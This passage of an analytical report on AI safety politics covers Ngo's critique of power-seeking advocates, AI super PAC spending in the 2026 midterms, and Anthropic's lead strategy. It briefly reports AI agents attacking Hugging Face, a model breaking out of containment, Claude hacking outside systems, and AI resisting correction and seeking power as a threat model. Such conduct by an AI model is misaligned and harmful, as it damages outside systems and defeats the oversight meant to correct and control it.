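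Ngo later added that people who believe it is their job to "ensure" that AI goes well will see anyone unreasonable as a threat to the plan, and will try to control them. This provokes resistance, which worries the planners more and gives them a reason to seek still more control. Ngo thought this might be the most important lesson in practice, and advised such people to make contributions that would help if the wider world cooperated. The only person he thought might be exempt was the US president.

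### The comparison, feature by feature

"Power-seeking" is also the term researchers in Ngo's field use for the behaviour they fear in AI, though his post didn't compare advocates with machines. The comparison is more accurate in some respects than in others.

The wish to "ensure" a good outcome resembles the open-ended goals that worry AI researchers. An advocate who has cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5% can try to cut it to 2.5%, and when everyone's life is at stake, the remaining risk still seems worth almost any effort. No amount of control brings the risk to zero, so the goal itself has no stopping point. Someone with a limited task, such as designing a test for one dangerous ability, can stop when it is done.

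Omohundro's robot resists correction because it judges every proposed change by the goal it already has. Carlsmith explored a human version of this in *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, a series of essays from 2024. According to a common argument, an AI with slightly different values from ours could, if it became powerful enough, create a world we would find worthless. Carlsmith pointed out that people's values also differ. Anyone who followed the argument to its conclusion would have to distrust other humans with great power, and might end up trusting only themselves.

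Carlsmith wanted to avoid that conclusion. In his view, an AI that turns the world into paperclips is bad both because it has the wrong goal and because it kills and robs everyone in its way. He thought people who object to this should themselves be tolerant, deal fairly and respect other people's boundaries, because otherwise they would differ from the AI only in having better goals.

Advocates have sometimes resisted correction. While writing the second part of *What just happened?*, Ngo discovered that he had once strongly downvoted a forum post that touched on the community's reluctance to challenge AI companies. He thinks he did it because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. But people who publish their mistakes are much easier to correct than Omohundro's robot. Ngo disclosed the downvote himself, and in the same essay he withdrew a charge against Dario Amodei after seeing new evidence.

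The evidence on secrecy is mixed. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thought OpenAI's board structure was well-intentioned. But in comments published by Fortune (2023), he called the board "undemocratic and unaccountable" and objected that it had acted on secret information without explaining itself. Keeping secrets can also mean giving up power. In 2024 Ngo listed withholding research as a form of power-seeking, yet in 2026 he praised MIRI for keeping its research private to avoid speeding up AI. Both views can be right, because a company that hides a method can still profit from it, whereas MIRI mostly gave up credit and attention. Leahy and Gabe accused other advocates of hiding what they want, which is the kind of secrecy most like a deceptive AI's.

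Advocates most resemble the AI they fear when they treat power as useful for any plan. One reason Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI was to keep its options open, much as Turner's agent does. Preparing for an uncertain future is sensible, but this reasoning would support acquiring almost any kind of influence.

Buterin wrote about such arguments in *Galaxy brain resistance* (2025). The title phrase refers to how hard it is to misuse a style of argument to defend something you had already decided to do for other reasons. He wrote, "if your arguments can justify anything, then your arguments imply nothing." The argument for gaining power now to do good later is an extreme example of one that is easy to misuse, because an altruist and an egoist can follow the same plan until the time comes to use the power. An advocate can make it harder to misuse by saying in advance what the power is for and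 when to judge the results. Open Philanthropy partly did this when it planned to review its OpenAI grant after three years.

Resistance to removal is the weakest part of the comparison. Most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman soon gave up their own seats, and Karnofsky and many safety researchers left voluntarily, whereas Altman was much better at avoiding removal than any of them.

### What can stop an advocate

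Researchers fear a power-seeking AI mainly because it might be far more capable than anyone trying to stop it. But ordinary opponents have repeatedly stopped safety advocates. Voters in Oregon rejected Flynn, a court sent Bankman-Fried to prison, and OpenAI's staff helped defeat its board.

Advocates also can't act as a single agent, since they disagree about almost everything. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* describes how they failed even to keep a name for themselves. They replaced "AI safety" with "AI alignment" because outsiders kept using the old name, but outsiders then adopted the new one too. Yudkowsky proposed "AI Notkilleveryoneism", which outsiders couldn't take over, but few of his allies wanted it either. Disagreement is a weaker safeguard, though, if the people who disagree depend on the same few donors.

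All these checks could fail if a small group controlled a superintelligent AI that did what it was told. In the comments on the first part of *What just happened?*, Wei Dai, a longtime member of the rationalist community, said that around 2013 MIRI planned to build a friendly, self-improving AI with a small team. By 2016, he said, it was moving towards an AI that would carry out a "pivotal act", a single action that would prevent others from causing a catastrophe. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI itself still planned in 2016 to build a self-improving AI. Dai cited MIRI's earlier statements, the lack of any clear retraction, and what a former employee had told him.

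MIRI never came close to building such a system, but *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo, quotes Yudkowsky as saying in 2017 that success "essentially has to go through trusting me or Nate Soares to actually work". He may have been right about how few people understood the problem. But if such a team had succeeded, nobody could have voted it out. The comparison with AI is therefore much more serious for advocates who want to build superintelligence than for those who raise money or advise a senator.

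### Ngo's critics

Some readers of Ngo's 2024 post thought his label, "power-seeking", would fit any effective campaign. One gave the example of Alice, who goes to networking events because she wants a job in housing policy, and said hardly anyone would object to this or call it power-seeking. Ngo agreed about a single event, but said the term would fit if Alice took every opportunity to pitch herself to the most powerful people she could find. He also wanted advocates to gain less power, not just seek it more tactfully, because he thought power itself provokes resistance. In his view, caring about competence would mean trying less hard to get their own candidate appointed, and caring about legitimacy would make it easier for opponents to block their ideas.

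Ngo's answer about Alice is reasonable, but it leaves his first claim vague. Trade unions and environmental groups also raise money, recruit students and hire people who believe in their cause. To show that AI safety is unusual, someone would have to compare how much each movement does these things relative to its size.

Other readers objected that Ngo had overlooked his own employer, OpenAI, which they said was seeking far more power than any advocacy group. They added that much of what he called power-seeking came from people trying to stop OpenAI. One reader compared him to a tobacco company employee advising anti-smoking campaigners, and said that the advice might be good but he should say where he works. Ngo added a disclosure and a note saying that the public already expects companies to seek power. This only partly answers the objection, because OpenAI stood to benefit if its critics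 became less influential. However, Ngo has criticised power-seeking by advocates even more harshly since leaving OpenAI, so loyalty to his employer can't fully explain his view.

Another reader doubted that competent officials and public trust would be enough, and thought the world would need people in power who had a rare combination of qualities and were much more like the advocates themselves. Ngo suspected that this belief came from a bias that makes people who expect doom overrate power. The reader denied it, but also wanted any gain in power to come with limits on its use, and was suspicious of people who ask for trust before they know what they will do with the power. The reader's worry was nearly the same as Buterin's, even though the reader thought Ngo's advice was inadequate.

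The later reader who thought Ngo had underestimated partisanship gave the post a score of zero, and believed that only deep changes to the American electoral system could solve the problem. Advocates need public attention to get laws passed, so they have to accept some polarisation, and Ngo said little about how much. The criticism weakens his hope that growing alarm will bring most people into one coalition, but not his warning about control, since partisan opponents will look for evidence that advocates gained their positions quietly.

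### From advice to accusation

By 2025 Ngo was more worried about what advocates would do with influence they already had. In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, Ngo (2025) told an audience of effective altruists that their movement had become large enough to do serious harm. He blamed environmentalists for worsening climate change by blocking nuclear power, and thought AI safety advocates could make similar mistakes. They might, for example, make it easier for an AI to take over by centralising control over AI. He didn't want anything so sensitive to be run by people driven by guilt and a sense of heroic responsibility.

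One commenter, David Mathers, thought Ngo was pushing the politics of the technology industry's right wing, and pointed out that many people on the American left already feared concentrated power. Ngo agreed that they feared it in companies, but thought political insiders would find it harder to oppose the growth of the state.

In 2026 he went much further, writing in *What just happened?* that the alignment community had "lost any moral right to try to gain power on altruistic grounds". He called the tendency to bring about the opposite of one's stated goals "pessimization", and argued that nobody should entrust great power to people who do this or to communities that fail to hold them accountable.

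His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's judgments of its answers. Christiano and other safety researchers at OpenAI worked on it as a step towards supervising more powerful AI. It later helped make ChatGPT pleasant to use, and ChatGPT's success brought many billions of dollars into AI development. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had instead trained it on examples of good dialogue. Ngo disputes this, citing an OpenAI experiment in which people preferred answers from a small model trained with RLHF to answers from a model over 100 times larger that had learned from examples. Beth Barnes, a researcher who tests AI models, cautioned that the small model was probably fitted too closely to the people judging it.

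Ngo also criticizes the "overhang" argument, which holds that making easy progress now will prevent a sudden and more dangerous jump later. He found that people had used it to defend faster work on algorithms, more investment and better public understanding of what AI could do, each time assuming that something else would slow AI down. If advocates speed up every ingredient, nothing is left to slow it down. The overhang argument is a good example of what Buterin warned about, because it can excuse almost any contribution to the race.

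Some commenters doubted that Ngo's history proved bad judgement. One asked how much progress there would have been on safety if nobody had openly tried to do alignment research. Another suggested that making AI more capable was much easier than making it safe, and that warning people about powerful AI was bound to inspire some of them to build it. If so, a wiser community might not have done much better. Ngo says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, and that he is arguing about whether to trust people who achieve the opposite of what they intended. But trust should depend on what those people could have foreseen, and by that standard the overhang arguments are better evidence against them than the success of ChatGPT.

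Ngo doesn't object to advocates having power if they gained it honestly and have the integrity to match. He names Kokotajlo as an example of integrity, but a commenter pointed out that people listen to Kokotajlo partly because he used to work at OpenAI. If Kokotajlo had been more cautious and never joined, he might have had trouble getting noticed. In early 2023, the commenter's research group thought of several ways to make AI more capable and kept quiet about them. It got almost no credit for this and struggled to raise money and keep its staff.

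*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* argues that preventing a disaster will take far more political power than the advocates have, which is nearly the opposite of Ngo's conclusion. It reasons that if winning a dispute with management takes half of a company's staff, and only 5% are worried enough to join in, advocates should concentrate on recruiting. The essay also defends trying to alarm the US government, which Ngo considers a mistake. It argues that this is one of the few ways to restrain a company like Musk's xAI, since better norms among advocates would have no effect on a company that ignores them.

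Another reply in 2026 called Ngo's focus on norms politically naive and urged advocates to work with money and power. Its author wanted to split the field into three arms. The intellectual arm would do the thinking, and the political and capital arms would promote the results to legislators, executives and investors. The author argued that even a flawed regulator changes more in the real world than a well-behaved community of researchers can. The author thought the intellectual arm should have authority over the other two, but didn't explain how researchers would keep control of the people with the money.

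## 2025 and 2026: super PACs and the midterm elections

By 2026 advocates had built a political arm of sorts in response to the AI industry. In 2025 AI companies used their influence in Washington to seek a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. The Senate rejected the ban that July by 99 votes to 1, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli summary of a Politico investigation. A month later, some of the industry's richest investors began raising money for the midterm elections.

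### Two networks and their nonprofits

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, traced its method to the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. The method is to raise a huge fund, spend it against candidates who favour regulation the industry opposes, and support friendly candidates in both parties. If it works, the group may not have to spend much, because legislators will try to avoid becoming the next target.

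*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave the network $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, started Public First a few months later to counter it. Their network supports binding rules for frontier labs. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic researchers also contributed. Each network has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans, so it can work in both parties' primaries.

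Super PACs must name their donors, but the nonprofits that often work beside them usually don't have to. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) uses the common term "dark money" for groups that spend on elections without disclosing their sources. When such a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the public filing can name the nonprofit but not the original donor. Early in the campaign, the forum post *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* noted that nobody had disclosed who funded the $3.48 million that Public First's super PACs had spent by then. It also found that most ads from groups on both sides didn't mention AI and were instead about health care, the cost of living and corruption.

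Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, on condition that the money not be used on elections. The condition may not limit the nonprofit's total election spending, because the gifts can free up its other money. Suppose a nonprofit with $10 million plans to split it equally between lobbying and elections. If a company gives it $5 million for lobbying only, the nonprofit can move its original lobbying money to elections and spend $10 million on them instead of $5 million, without breaking the condition. Outsiders can't tell whether Public First did anything like this. Amodei's personal gift went to the network's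 election committees.

Two populist groups joined the contest later. Guardrails Alliance, which launched in June 2026, raises money from teachers' and professors' unions and from people who work in the AI industry. It says it aims to make AI money "politically toxic". Tomorrow Together, led by the Democratic strategists Rob Flaherty and Karthik Ganapathy, also attacks candidates it considers too close to the industry. According to Gage, these populists think the main problem is who controls AI, while Public First's supporters worry more about what the technology itself might do.

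### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier AI. When he ran for Congress in the twelfth district, in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its main target. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent just over $8 million against him in the Democratic primary and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Politico reports that all the supporters of regulation together spent $19 million for him. Using federal records, Sledge (2026) calculates in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks together spent $21.3 million for and against Bores, 42% of their primary spending. Bores finished second in June to Micah Lasher, a fellow assembly member.

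Bores, who wrote a law that Leading the Future disliked, lost even though his supporters spent about twice as much as the group did. Leading the Future could claim credit for his defeat, but Lasher was the favourite from the start. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks began. If so, the attacks may have made Bores better known and more popular. Calvin supported the same cause as Bores, so his account needs checking against independent polls.

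Lasher was also an odd beneficiary of Leading the Future's spending. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) points out that he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. Voters who cared about AI could reasonably have chosen either man, so Bores's defeat is weak evidence of how popular AI regulation was.

Advertising could still have mattered in this race. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. The effects were larger in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels. Each side may therefore have won some votes in New York and lost about as many to the other side's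 advertisements. The size of either effect can't be determined from the final result, but having more outside money wasn't enough to win, as Carrick Flynn's supporters had found in Oregon in 2022.

Leading the Future also wanted to deter other legislators, and the evidence on whether it succeeded is mixed. Anton Leicht wrote afterwards that congressional leaders were encouraging members not to take any position on AI. But the campaign angered many OpenAI employees. Brockman told them he had no plans to give a second $25 million, and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he wouldn't give again. Bores thought the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

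### Ten of 17 and 41 of 48

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. By Bloomberg's count, published by NDTV Profit, voters had elected 10 of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed (59%) and 41 of Leading the Future's 48 (85%). Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. It lost one on 11 November, when the Democrat Scott Colom defeated Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith, according to PBS News' *Scott Colom wins Senate election in Mississippi* (2026). Bloomberg didn't name the other race, so Leading the Future's final number of winners is either 41 or 42.

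These percentages mostly reflect whom each network chose to support. A group can get a high success rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. A better measure of effectiveness is how many more of its candidates won than would have won without its help.

Suppose, with invented odds, that one group backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 25% chance. It should expect about 41 wins, or 86%, even if its money has no effect. A second group, backing 17 candidates who each have a 50% chance, should expect 8.5 wins on the same assumption. Ten wins would be slightly better than expected, but that could easily be luck, since a fair coin tossed 17 times will land heads at least 10 times about 31% of the time.

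WIRED found that most of the roughly $10 million Leading the Future spent on the general election went to safe seats. Its largest spending in a competitive race supported Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost. It also backed Hyde-Smith and the Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who all lost. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, whom the network had supported in his primary, beat Scott Singer, a Republican backed by Public First.

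Party seems to explain the results better than funding does. Public First's winners included the Democrats Manny Rutinel, who had written Colorado's AI law, and Scott Wiener, who had written California's. Most of the Republicans it supported in close races lost, as did most of those Leading the Future supported. The November results also leave out some of the races where the money most plausibly helped. Public First spent more than $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, whose difficult race was the North Carolina primary in March, which she narrowly won.

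### What the totals count

Public First says it put more than $63 million into the midterms, and Bloomberg reports at least $54 million for Leading the Future. Public records show much lower figures, mainly because they cover different things.

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| More than $63 million | Public First's own figure for its midterm effort |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's spending, according to Bloomberg |
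| $72.3 million | Spending for or against candidates that AI-focused super PACs had reported by 6 November: $44.4 million by supporters of regulation, including the populists, and $27.9 million by the industry's side |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats, from Molly White's tracker |
| More than $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups, according to Campaign Legal Center |

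The last figure is the amount donors gave, including money the groups hadn't spent. Adding up the accounts of every committee in a network can also count the same dollars twice. Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52.16 million by 14 October, but $47 million of this went to other committees, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026). The main committee reported no direct spending for or against candidates. Adding the $47 million to what the other committees spent on advertisements would count much of it twice.

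Public First's figure is $18.6 million higher than the $44.4 million that all the supporters of regulation together reported. The difference may include advertisements about policy, spending on state elections, staff and gifts to other groups, such as the $3 million it gave to a committee supporting Wiener. Outsiders cannot check this without its full accounts. Estimates of the industry's spending on Graham alone also vary, from $3.2 million to $4.8 million.

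Committees had to file reports by 3 December covering their finances up to 23 November. Those reports should correct many of the totals, because they cover salaries, transfers and late donations as well as advertisements. But they can't show who gave to the nonprofits. Early coverage of the filings, such as Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026), focused on much larger donors.

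### The national swing and the data centers

Democrats gained at least 45 House seats and nine Senate seats. The president's party usually loses ground in midterms, and voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* noted. Only 2 of the 40 candidates who received at least $100,000 from Musk won. Graham lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, but her party was losing seats across the country, so her defeat is hard to blame mainly on who paid for her advertisements.

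The figures for outside spending in general fit this explanation. Only 3% of the money that the main Republican Senate super PAC spent on decided races supported the winning side, compared with 100% for WinSenate, on the Democratic side (PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026)). A sudden loss of competence among Republican strategists doesn't explain this gap. The side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races (69%), but donors prefer likely winners, so this doesn't show that the money caused the victories.

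Anger over data centers was much stronger than in earlier elections. By Gage's count, voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 local measures. These votes are better evidence of public opinion than the congressional results, because voters were answering a specific question. However, the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) reports that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from bans to rules about zoning and approval. Voters could also oppose data centers because of noise and electricity use without worrying about losing control of AI.

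In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. More said this about corruption, the cost of living and Iran, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #85*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. They call AI's effect on the congressional results unclear, which is believable because the Center would have liked to report that its issue had decided the election. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, suggest that AI mattered partly through other complaints, including the economy and the feeling that government serves the rich.

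The populist groups can claim the best record, because all 11 of their targets lost. Both groups targeted Ohio senator Jon Husted, so the 11 targets were ten candidates. Nine were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, and a national swing to his own party can't explain his defeat. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against him. The group also spent $300,000 supporting the woman who beat him. His defeat is stronger evidence that the tactic works than the other nine, though one race can't establish it.

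A fair test of all these groups would compare the candidates they supported or attacked with candidates they ignored, matching them by party, their district's 2024 vote, and their popularity before the advertisements began.

### Answering money with money

Advocates who defend Public First argue that someone had to oppose Leading the Future, because a legislator who expects $8 million of attack ads for writing a safety law may decide not to write one. They say other legislators will take Bores's defeat as a warning if no one helps him, even if the attacks didn't cause it. Leicht reports that some political operatives considered the fight in New York unavoidable for this reason.

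The industry also has an advantage after the election, because blocking a law takes far fewer allies than passing one. A bill has to pass both houses, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a presidential veto. But candidates don't always adopt their funders' positions. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then backed state AI regulation that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, wants federal "guardrails".

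By November the supporters of regulation had outspent Leading the Future in the reported races by about 1.6 to 1. This weakens the claim that they were only trying to keep up, although the industry's supporters had other ways to spend. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to help Republicans. Leading the Future also kept more than $20 million for later.

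Critics reply that this turns safety into one more donor interest. The Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic among a very small group of AI companies and investors trying to buy influence over their own regulation, and compares them with oil and drug companies. Voters can't easily distinguish Anthropic's $40 million from any other company's attempt to get the laws it prefers, especially when the ads attack a candidate over health care and never mention AI.

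Leicht's objection in *The Flood* is more practical. He supports political spending on safety but thinks too few organisations control it. When one well-known network endorses a candidate, its opponents have a reason to defeat that candidate and can raise money to do so. They may need only a fraction of what the network spent, so the network spends more and provokes them further. Other politicians see the expensive fight and avoid the subject.

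Leicht also thinks concentrated funding narrows what politicians feel able to propose. In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted a bill that would have set strong federal rules for frontier AI in exchange for overriding many state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that the group's strategy was reasonable. But a legislator who cares about safety and wants a different compromise may conclude that advocates will punish her for trying it.

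His remedy is a wide range of organisations, including separate ones for national security conservatives, technology enthusiasts and left-wing populists. He thinks a group needs enough money to help politicians find a message they can defend to their own voters. Beyond that, more money mostly buys advertisements in fights that are very hard to win. This fits the research on general elections. Advocates had another reason to consider his remedy after November, because most of the Republicans Public First backed in competitive races lost, and any bill will still need some Republican votes in the Senate.

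Leicht knows that his plan may sound undemocratic, and says he would have preferred to reform campaign finance. But he argues that the money is coming anyway, because employees of AI companies will soon be rich enough to spend heavily on politics. If the money reaches every camp, no party will gain by campaigning against it. That may be good tactics, but it would also make the donors' influence harder for voters to reject than if the money came from a concentrated network they could oppose.

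Leading the Future says it will continue into 2028, and Public First also plans to continue. In November the Democratic National Committee announced that presidential candidates who want to take part in its debates must promise to denounce certain advertisements that super PACs or political nonprofits run for them or against their Democratic rivals. The rule doesn't cover advertisements that discuss only policy, which Anthropic's restricted gifts can presumably still pay for.

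## 2026: Anthropic and the argument for staying in the lead

Anthropic could afford to give $40 million to Public First's nonprofit because it had become one of the two leading AI companies. By 2026 Anthropic was the largest test yet of whether people who fear AI can reduce the danger by building it themselves.

Dario Amodei calls his argument for staying in the lead the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that this means showing that responsible practices are possible, so that competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to adopt them. He does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He admits there is a "real tension", because a company can do more to improve its rivals' practices when it is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

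Amodei concludes that Anthropic can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. This can't be checked directly, because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, but his argument implies that rivals will copy the company's practices, including the expensive ones. It also implies that Anthropic's commercial weight will give it an influence over policy that a research institute wouldn't have, and that when the company is ahead, it will use some of its lead to make AI safer.

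### What rivals have copied

Some readers doubted from the start that anyone would copy Anthropic. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's early account of its strategy, Matuschak complained that the company hadn't explained why other labs would pay attention to its safety work.

Amodei argues that rival companies pay attention when they lose recruits. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which one it was. He says those companies almost always take more interest in a practice after a few candidates mention it. This is plausible, because good researchers are scarce, but the only evidence is his own account. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea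 of the practice's importance.

The clearest public example came in September 2026, when Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Altman followed with the same promise for OpenAI within days, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Musk, whose company xAI is another rival, wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitment. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property, and it is unclear how much access either company has given.

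The record is worse for practices that cost more. That autumn Nathan Calvin of Encode AI listed nine things Anthropic had done that he thought didn't fit its image, and Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had helped safety but hurt its business. Mowshowitz reproduces both lists. Amodei says Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate research that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes advertise their own models as more permissive. He also believes Anthropic was the first frontier company to stop selling to businesses controlled from China, and is still the only one to have done so.

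Amodei can fairly cite these as real sacrifices, but they are also evidence against the race to the top. By his own account, no rival copied the ban on sales, and some used Anthropic's strict filters to compete for its customers.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The third version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

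The change follows from the argument for leading. If Anthropic is level with OpenAI and stops, OpenAI goes ahead, and in Anthropic's view a less careful company then has the most advanced AI. So a pause makes sense only when Anthropic is far enough ahead to stop without losing its lead. But a company with close rivals is under the most pressure to cut corners, and the new policy removes the promise to pause in that situation.

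Calvin included the change in his list. He also criticised Anthropic for writing a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" that places no binding limits on how it uses models internally. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic didn't hide the new policy, and it released a risk report of more than 100 pages the same week, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #157*. But the old pledge was meant to take away that flexibility. Outsiders can't easily catch Anthropic misusing its discretion, though they could have caught it breaking a promise to stop.

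The company's next actions are more encouraging than what it wrote. Amodei says Anthropic had its first models of the powerful Mythos class in February but didn't make them generally available until June. Until then, it offered them only to selected partners, who used them to find and fix weaknesses in their own computer systems. He estimates that Anthropic lost a significant part of a lead of several months by doing this. Mowshowitz suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several of the cases on Amodei's list, though he doesn't say whether this was one of them.

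The Mythos delay is the best evidence that Anthropic will use its lead for safety. It gave defenders time to prepare for attacks by people misusing AI. It is weaker evidence about loss of control, because researchers might need years to solve that problem, and Anthropic has never been years ahead.

### The quarrel with the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic also fell out with the US defence department. The company had refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to *I Was Wrong About Anthropic*, a critical post on the personal blog Tech Trenches. Officials threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which could have devastated its business.

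Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job*, reports that the White House was looking for a compromise because the military needed the technology. Then someone leaked a memo in which Amodei attacked OpenAI and called Trump a petty dictator. Amodei apologised the next day. On 26 March a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, with what Mowshowitz called a "scathing opinion" (*AI #162*).

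The White House would probably not have looked for a compromise with a research institute that objected to military surveillance. It needed something from Anthropic, so the episode is some evidence that commercial success brings influence. But it also shows how much a successful company has to lose. Tech Trenches adds that American forces kept using Claude, through the software company Palantir, to analyse intelligence and simulate battles in the war with Iran. Anthropic had objected to particular uses, not to military work in general.

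The government and Anthropic clashed again in June, when the government placed export controls on the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after users got around Fable's safeguards. Albergotti, in *Anthropic takes the path of most resistance*, blamed Anthropic for praising its safety measures so highly that their failure came as a shock. He thought the company could have avoided all these fights. If he is right, the fights are poor evidence that Anthropic acted on principle, but avoiding them would have required the company to say less about the dangers it saw.

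### The draft bill

In October someone leaked a bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. In *AI #191*, Mowshowitz described it as similar to but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill. The leak was damaging because it showed what Anthropic asked for in private.

The draft would have let the commerce secretary use an independent evaluator's assessment to support a request that a federal court block a model with dangerous capabilities and inadequate safeguards. The court could have blocked internal use of the model as well as its release. In return, Congress would have overridden significant parts of state AI law.

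Mowshowitz thought this was a bad trade. He wanted the government to be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards, since a loss of control could be permanent. He also pointed out that the company would probably choose the evaluator the government relied on. And he objected to the draft's thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, because the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have fallen below them.

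Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He said the draft separately required companies to report when a model broke out of containment and got into outside systems, which seems to cover something like the Hugging Face attack. He wanted courts to guard against the government abusing the power to block models. That worry was reasonable, since Anthropic had spent much of the year fighting the government, but it was also convenient for the company.

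Cimino promised to narrow the preemption. Amodei went further in his November essay, writing that any federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to do more in most areas, and that obeying the law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both points.

Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. He said the same about a letter to Congress that had blamed Claude's hacking of outsiders on a badly configured test rather than misaligned goals. He also said it about a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". That comment conflicts with a footnote in his own essay, where he writes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

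Anthropic has moved policy in a safer direction at other times. Amodei says it played a key role in passing California's SB 53, a safety law for frontier developers, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he called for giving the government power to block releases, when few people in Washington were asking for it. But the October draft raises concerns about how Anthropic uses such influence in private. The company improved its position after the draft leaked, and nobody knows whether it would have done so otherwise.

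### Slowing down and going public

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for the industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to help build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The Hugging Face attack also alarmed him. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

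He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He now thought that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: place evaluators inside each company, have companies in democratic countries agree to limit the pace of progress, and try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators.

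If Amodei is right that the models became useful to study only recently, somebody had to build them before safety researchers could learn from them, which supports Anthropic's decision to join the race. But he now needs other companies and governments to cooperate, and being in the lead has not given him the power to make them. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the essay and that Trump rejected a slowdown. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. It had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China.

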